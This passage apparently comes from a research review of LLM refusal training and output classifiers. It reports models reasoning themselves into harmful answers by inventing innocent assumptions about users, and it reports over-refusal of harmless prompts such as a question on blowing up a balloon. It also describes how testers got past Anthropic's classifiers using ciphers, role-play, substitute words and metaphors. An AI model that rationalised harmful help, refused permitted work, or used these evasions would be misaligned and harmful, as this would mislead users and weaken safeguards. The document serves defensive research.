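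A model can also reason its way into answering a harmful request. Yong and Bach (2026) found in *Self-Jailbreaking* that reasoning models did this after further training on harmless mathematics or programming tasks. Some invented innocent assumptions about the user to justify helping. Such a model has understood the request, so making the wording plainer would not prevent this.

Wang, Tang and colleagues, in *More Thinking, Less Talking*, accept that explicit safety reasoning makes models much more robust, but warn that visible reasoning can leak harmful information and show attackers how the model decides. For example, a model could set out dangerous details in its reasoning before refusing in its final answer.

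It is also unclear how well safety reasoning carries over between languages. BlueDot Impact's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* suggests that a model trained on safety reasoning in English may apply it less well when reasoning in another language, and that translating the reasoning examples would help. It presents this as an interpretation, not a proof.

Training a model to copy only a reasoning model's refusals may not work at all. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained three small open models to imitate the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini, hoping to protect them from jailbreaks in multiple languages. The training made the models less safe.

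### Changing the answers that models learn

Many models refuse in almost the same words every time. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B Instruct 1,000 harmful requests and found that half of its answers began with "I cannot provide information". A model can learn to produce such a phrase without learning much about the request.

To test this, they trained a model to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, an unrelated fixed sentence, or a natural answer written for each request. The model learned both fixed answers equally quickly, and within about 100 training steps it reproduced either one almost perfectly, even for harmful requests outside the training set. The first training update to the model's output layer would also be about the same size for both fixed answers, and seven to eight times larger than for the natural answers.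 The model therefore seems to learn a fixed refusal as an added habit, while a natural answer draws on language it already uses.

Zhang and colleagues then tested which kind of answer lasts through further training. They trained three base models on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests, then on another 10,000 harmless instructions. The table shows the share of harmful test requests that got answers rated 3 or higher on a five-point harm scale, before and after the second round of training.

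| Base model | Fixed refusals | Ordinary chat-model refusals | Natural answers about the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 46.5% → 63.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 18.3% → 73.2% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 37.7% → 68.7% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

Natural answers worked best in every row, but all three models still gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests after the extra training. The advantage was also smaller under a stricter measure, the share of answers with usable harmful details. In a separate check on Llama 3 8B before the extra training, that share was 27.5% without safety training, 23.5% with fixed refusals and 20.8% with natural answers.

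Kim and Kim (2026) studied the effect on harmless requests in *Refuse without Refusal*. They divided the usual refusal into a stock phrase ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and the reasons that follow it. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, varying only the form of the answers to the harmful ones. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B answered two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless requests that resemble them.

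| Training answers to harmful requests | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, then reasons | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Stock phrase only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Stock phrase at the end | 2% | 4% | 60% | 54% |
| Reasons only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

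The model trained on both stock phrases and reasons refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the one trained on reasons alone gave instructions. Reasons that named the requested action helped most, probably because they direct the model to what makes a request harmful.

The improvement comes with a small loss of safety. Mistral 7B answered none of the MaliciousInstruct requests in the condition that combined a stock phrase with reasons, 6% in the condition with reasons alone, and 8% in the condition where the reasons named the action. Kim and Kim call safety comparable across the conditions, which is fair for most of their tests but generous for this one.

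Their other experiments suggest that any fixed opening can make a model answer fewer harmless questions. When every answer to a harmful request began with "Thank you for asking!" followed by reasons, Llama answered only 44% of the harmless XSTest questions, compared with 71% without the greeting. Using 15 different refusal phrases instead of one raised the share answered from 39% to 55%. A repeated opening seems easy for the model to associate with risky-looking words, much as harmless phrases can become refusal triggers.

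They tested that association directly by adding the stock phrase only to answers about requests containing a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless questions containing it that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, while the rates for "kill" and "steal" hardly changed. The result for "money" is less clear, because the rate fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word, but also to 42% when any of the other four words was chosen.

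The closest evidence on unusual wording comes from four benchmarks that include jailbreak-style requests. Llama gave harmful answers to 25% of these requests after training on stock phrases alone, 21% with phrases and reasons, and 20% with reasons alone. For Mistral, the figures were 27%, 16% and 15%. The reasons seem to provide the extra protection, and removing the stock phrase mainly reduces false refusals. Neither study measured how refusals change when the same request is rewritten from plain prose into verse, dialect or archaic English.

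"Deep alignment" trains a model on answers that begin to comply with a harmful request and then turn into a refusal, so that safety depends less on the first few words of the answer. Klerings and colleagues tested whether this also makes refusals less sensitive to grammar. In Gemma 2 9B, the gap in attack success rate between commands and the worst grammatical form narrowed only from 25 points to 19. With 100 requests, chance could explain a change of that size. When Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues combined deep alignment with natural answers in Llama 3 8B, the rate of harmful answers after safety training rose from 35.1% to 63.8%.

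### Checking the answer as well as the question

A separate classifier can block a harmful exchange even when the model fails to refuse. It has an advantage over the model if it can judge the answer, because a request may only hint at a dangerous substance, while an answer useful to an attacker has to supply the details. Models also usually answer in ordinary prose, whatever the style of the question, so the classifier can work on the kind of text it handles best. And because it only labels text, it has no instructions to follow that could compete with safety.

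The chance that a harmful answer reaches the user is a product:

harmful answers delivered = a × m

Here a is the chance that the model gives a harmful answer, and m is the chance that the classifier misses it. In the poetry study, the average rates of unsafe answers were about 8% for prose prompts and 43% for verse prompts. A classifier that missed 5% of harmful answers would cut these rates to 0.4% and 2.2%. If the model also answered the poems in verse, and the classifier missed half of the harmful answers written that way, the rate for verse prompts would be 21.5%. The protection an output classifier gives therefore depends on the style of the answer.

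Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one classifier for requests and another for answers. Anthropic writes a list of what is allowed and forbidden, the "constitution", and uses Claude to generate many example requests and answers from it. It then translates these examples into other languages and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. The classifiers learn from this varied wording, but they could still share the main model's weakness on styles that the examples leave out. Anthropic can add new examples without retraining the main model.

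In a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They added 23.7% to computing costs. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

People did better than the automated attacks. In February 2025, 339 participants in a public demonstration tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four got all eight answers, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single approach that worked on every question. Successful participants used ciphers, role-play and harmless substitutes for dangerous words, so unusual wording remained one of the system's weak points.

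Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that an answer can look innocent to a classifier that sees only the answer if it replaces the names of chemicals with harmless words or describes them in metaphors. So they built an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the question. If the question sets up the substitution, the classifier can use it to interpret the answer.

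Disguised answers also tend to be worse. Two attacks that disguised the output lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the science questions of GPQA Diamond from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%, which are jailbreak taxes of 34% and 56% by the earlier definition. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the difference between the two suggests attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

The exchange classifier took more compute to run, so the team added lighter stages that pass only suspicious exchanges to it. The table compares four versions. Paid testers attacked the systems to find serious weaknesses, defined as attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

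| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

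The clearest result is the drop in added computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the computation for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

The gain in safety is less certain. With one weakness found in 198,000 attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 0.028 per thousand, above the older design's measured rate of 0.019. The three newer versions together had 8 weaknesses in almost a million attempts, which is better evidence that judging questions and answers together helps. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing, but experts outside the paid program found universal jailbreaks for the version with the small classifier, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

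The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports a drop of 87%, from the 0.38% published in 2025 to 0.05%, or about one query in 2,000, for the final system. Compared with the older design in the table, which refused 0.073% of queries, the drop is about a third. These rates are averages over all traffic, most of which is probably in ordinary prose, so they do not measure how often the system blocks a harmless poem or a question in dialect.

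The final system's first stage is a probe on the internal activity of Claude itself. It costs almost nothing because the model has already done the computation. In one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

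A probe of this kind could catch requests that a model recognizes as harmful but answers anyway. The best probe let through about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 earlier attack attempts by people whose work the team had kept out of the training data. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so they worked better together.

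An internal signal of harm can still depend on wording. The circuit breakers described earlier responded reliably only to harmful requests phrased as commands. Ordinary refusals stopped most harmful requests in other grammatical forms. Klerings and colleagues also found that models with circuit breakers refused more of the harmless look-alikes.

Other developers also screen traffic in stages. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select content for a slower reasoning model to assess. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's first stage screens for sensitive topics such as biology, while Anthropic's screens for attempts to get around safeguards. A metaphorical poem could hide its topic from a topic filter, though a detailed answer in plain prose would probably reveal it.

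Anthropic built and tested these classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the results don't cover fraud, privacy or election disinformation. According to *Exstill*, the company deployed the first version with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. If later Claude Opus models had similar protection, that would help explain why Claude Opus 4.6 gave no unsafe answers about weapons of mass destruction in the humanities benchmark. Separate classifiers protect only models that a company runs itself, since anyone who downloads an open model can run it without them.
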